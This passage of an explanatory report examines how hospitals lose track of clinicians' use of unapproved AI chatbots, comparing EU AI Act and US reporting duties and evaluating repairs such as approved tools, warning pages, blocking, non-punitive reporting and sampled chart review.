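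Whether or not the chatbot is high-risk, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category aimed at the most capable models, must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may make companies more willing to report, but the doctor, who knows what happened, gets no similar assurance.

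| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Does it cover the doctor's question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the chatbot is high-risk |
| Keeping logs, monitoring and reporting (Article 26) | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the chatbot is high-risk, and only for logs the deployer controls |
| Monitoring after launch (Article 72) | Provider | August 2026, on paper | Only if the chatbot is high-risk |
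| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | August 2026, on paper | Only if the chatbot is high-risk and somebody connects it with the harm |
| Incident reports on general-purpose models (Article 55) | Company behind the model | August 2025 | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk and the company learns of the harm |

The chatbot company would probably have the account name, the time, the pasted text and the reply. The hospital's log would show that the doctor opened the blood results and later wrote a note. Neither Article 12 nor Article 26 requires anyone to connect the two records. If the family complained, the hospital would investigate why the doctor had missed a drug reaction, and the company would probably never hear about it. Even if both kept every log the Act requires, the hospital's record would still attribute the chatbot's mistake to the doctor.

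Even if the chatbot's maker reported an incident, the Austrian authority might learn of it only from the hospital. If the same company made the chatbot and the underlying model, and the chatbot was high-risk but not a medical device, the company would report to the AI Office. The AI Office must then inform the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based, which for a company based in Ireland would be the Irish authority.

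### The American approach

The United States relies more on privacy law, device regulation and voluntary guidance. Privacy law requires hospitals to log activity in their own systems, but it doesn't give them access to a doctor's private chatbot account. Hospitals must also analyse the risks to patient data, which is difficult if they don't know which tools staff use.

*Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 151 health care leaders by the email security company Paubox. Nearly nine in ten said security or compliance staff usually or always review AI-written code that touches patient data before it goes live. Yet 70% had found an AI-built tool handling such data without the knowledge of IT or security staff. Both can be true because reviews don't cover tools that staff never submit. Paubox sells security products to health care organisations,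 so it benefits from concern about the problem.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, including how users' behavior affects it. The request created no new duties. It could lead to better monitoring of an AI that reads scans, but it would not cover a general chatbot that nobody sells as a medical device.

The guidance that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published that month is broader because it covers AI tools that are not medical devices. It asks hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially to independent organisations, which could reveal patterns that no single hospital would notice. If an AI scribe drops the word "no" before a diagnosis once a year at each of 40 hospitals, an organisation that receives all the reports would see 40 similar mistakes a year. However, it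 wouldn't know how many notes the scribe had written, and hospitals can report only the cases in which they recognised AI's role.

An American doctor who pasted identifiable patient details into a personal chatbot account would probably have caused a privacy breach, which the hospital would have to address if it found out. Nobody would have a specific duty to report the missed drug reaction as an AI incident. As in Ontario, the official record would be more likely to include the privacy breach than the missed reaction.

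### Repairs that hospitals can try

Hospitals can repair parts of the record without waiting for a new law. The table compares six options by the record errors they address: missing entries, false entries, entries that name the wrong person or tool, and unrepresentative samples.

| Repair | Errors it can reduce | Has anyone measured an effect? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved tool that is as easy to use | Missing entries, and unrepresentative samples if staff also bring their hard questions | Only trends without a comparison group | Buying or building the tool and reviewing its logs |
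| A warning page that logs an acknowledgement | Missing entries, on work computers only | None reported | An extra click |
| Blocking | None directly, but it may reduce unrecorded use | Not reliably | Lost access, and use that moves to phones |
| Reporting without punishment | Missing incident reports and wrongly blamed people or tools | Not for clinical AI | Giving up some disciplinary power |
| Direct observation | All four, during the sessions observed | Yes for barcode scanning, not for private AI | Observers' time |
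| Sampled chart review with interviews | All four, if clinicians answer honestly | Yes for chart review, not for interviews about AI | Reviewers' and clinicians' time |

A supplier list like England's can help a hospital choose a tool, but it does not repair the record of what staff use.

### Approved tools

Providence, an American health system with 52 hospitals, expected staff to use ChatGPT on their personal computers if it blocked the site, so it built its own chat tool, ProvidenceChat. The tool keeps prompts away from OpenAI and Microsoft. *Why Providence created its own ChatGPT*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Providence monitors the questions and tells staff that it does.

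In about six weeks, 3,400 of Providence's 120,000 staff asked 82,000 questions, about 24 each. IT staff made up 46% of the users and clinical support staff 14%. IT and coding was the largest category of questions, at 32.3%, and medical questions were a small share. Providence let staff ask clinical questions but asked them not to base clinical decisions on the answers.

These figures come from an early launch and do not show whether staff stopped using ChatGPT. It is also unclear where clinicians asked their difficult clinical questions. If they kept asking ChatGPT, Providence gained a detailed log of recipe requests and coding problems but still had no record of the riskiest uses.

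Netskope's figures show health care staff moving from personal to managed AI tools. This is better evidence that people switch when they have a good alternative, although the figures include no comparison group. Managers at the Australian infrastructure companies still saw some shadow AI after official tools became available.

An approved tool also has to do the same jobs as the one it replaces. UCI Health, an academic health system in California, approved the AI scribe Abridge and some of Epic's AI features for patient data, but banned clinical use of ChatGPT and OpenEvidence. When it announced these rules, it had not approved any general chatbot for patient data. A doctor who wanted to turn a complicated discharge summary into plain English would have had to rely on Epic's built-in features, whether or not they were good enough.

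The veterans' health service supplied approved chat tools but still could not identify which notes the tools had helped write. Its planned guidance will not solve this unless the tools or their users also label the text.

### Warning pages and blocking

UCI Health announced a warning page for staff who open an external AI site on its computers. The page reminds them not to enter patient data, points to an approved tool for other work and lets them continue to the site. It logs the username and the site's address and category.

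This is cheap and would fill some gaps. A hospital could learn that radiologists visit an AI site much more often than other doctors, and ask them what they need. But the record of a visit doesn't show whether the doctor asked 20 questions about patients or none. The acknowledgement also records only an intention, like "will monitor" in the drug alert log, which often isn't followed by any monitoring. If a doctor clicks "Continue" and then pastes in a patient's history, the log is evidence only that the doctor knew the rule.

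The announcement gives no results, and a fall in logged visits would be hard to interpret. Suppose staff make 1,000 visits a week to AI sites from hospital computers and 500 from their phones. After the page appears, the numbers become 600 and 800. The hospital's log would show a 40% fall, but total use would have fallen by only 7%. If phone use had stayed at 500, the log would show the same 40% fall, but total use would have fallen by 27%.

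Blocking unapproved tools has the same problem, but worse. The one Australian organisation that had blocked them early and reported no shadow AI may have prevented it, or may have been unable to detect what staff did on their own devices. In surveys, lack of approval deterred some American hospital clinicians, but the few British GPs who reported a ban were more likely to use AI than their colleagues.

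Blocking AI tools probably deters casual users more than people who find AI very useful. It can still be worthwhile for a tool that leaks data, as an Ontario hospital decided about Otter.ai, but an empty log afterwards is weak evidence that people have stopped using the tool.

### Reporting without punishment

A clinician who used a private chatbot is often the only person who can correct the record. UCI Health asks staff to report accidental disclosures, but in the same announcement it calls clinical use of ChatGPT an information security and privacy violation. A doctor who realises that ChatGPT contributed to a mistake therefore cannot report this without admitting to a violation.

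A hospital could promise not to discipline staff who promptly disclose that AI contributed to an error, with exceptions for deliberate harm or selling data. It could not promise complete secrecy, since it may have to tell patients that their information has leaked. The promise not to discipline would also make it harder to punish careless staff who report themselves.

None of the hospitals discussed so far has tested whether such a promise increases reports about AI. The Australian nurses' fear of punishment suggests that it would help, as does the list experiment with Vietnamese students, which found much more cheating than direct questions did. But anonymously telling a researcher that you cheated is much easier than telling your employer that you may have harmed a patient.

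If the promise worked, the number of recorded AI incidents would rise. A hospital that judged its managers by that number would then give them a reason to discourage the reports it had just invited.

### Observing clinicians and asking about their notes

Direct observation has the best record of finding workarounds that logs miss, though most of the evidence comes from the barcode studies. Observing 100 fifteen-minute consultations would take 25 hours, few enough that a hospital could repeat the exercise each year.

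Observation should work less well for unapproved AI tools. A nurse has to give the drug while the observer is there, but a doctor can wait until the observer leaves and then open ChatGPT. Observers would probably learn why clinicians want an unapproved tool, for example because of a slow login, more reliably than how often they use one.

Asking about particular notes may work better. A hospital could pick 200 notes at random from the past week and ask each author whether they used AI, which tool they used and what they checked. A reviewer would then compare each note with test results, orders and any recording. At 20 minutes a note, this would take about 67 hours.

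If 20% of the authors said AI had helped, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points either way. For a hospital that produces 50,000 notes a year, the estimate would be roughly 7,000 to 13,000 AI-assisted notes. The hospital could use this estimate as a denominator that includes notes written with private tools, which its logs don't record. If half of the users didn't report their use, the estimate would be half the true number, so someone who cannot discipline the authors should ask the questions.

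Chart review has already exposed false entries, such as the Seoul hospital's "accepted" alerts. But 200 notes are too few to compare rates of rare harms with and without AI. If 2% contained a serious error, the reviewer would expect to find about four. If AI had helped with a fifth of the notes and didn't change the error rate, there would be about a 41% chance that all four errors were in the other notes, which would make AI look safer than it is. A hospital would need to repeat the review several times or include extra AI-assisted notes.

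### The dispute over monitoring staff

Some of these gaps would shrink if hospitals monitored their staff more closely. If the chat tool stores every prompt and reply, an investigator can compare them with the patient's record and find out whether an error came from the AI or the doctor. Providence also planned to use its logs to learn what staff needed. If many of them asked about blood test results, it could ask Epic to add that function.

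However, storing prompts puts patients' privacy at risk. If doctors paste medical histories into a chat tool, its log becomes another copy that a hacker could steal or a curious employee could read. Deleting logs sooner reduces this risk but also destroys evidence sooner. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law requires otherwise, so the Act does not settle how long a hospital should keep them.

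Staff prompts can reveal uncertainty that staff would not show a manager. A junior doctor might sensibly ask about a basic drug dose but fear that a manager would see the question as incompetence, and the Johns Hopkins experiment supports that fear. The AI Act addresses part of this concern. It treats AI intended to monitor employees' performance or behaviour as high-risk, and it requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI on them.

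No one yet knows how much AI use moves to personal devices when monitoring tightens. The Australian managers expected this shift, but the interviews with them did not measure it. Netskope's figures show that use of managed tools can grow quickly in organisations that monitor staff, but they don't show how much of the remaining use moved beyond the employer's monitoring.

On this evidence, logging prompts in a useful approved tool seems better than logging which websites staff visit. It records what the AI wrote, which an investigator needs, and clinicians get the tool in return for being monitored. The hospital should limit who can read the prompts and keep them out of performance reviews, or staff will have a good reason to go back to using AI on their phones.

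A hospital could test this by first introducing the logging in half of its departments, chosen at random. For 200 notes in each half, it could interview the doctor who wrote the note about every AI tool they had used, including on their phone. If about a fifth of notes involved a private tool, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about eight percentage points, or somewhat more because doctors in the same department tend to work alike. The test would miss a small shift to phones but should detect a large one.
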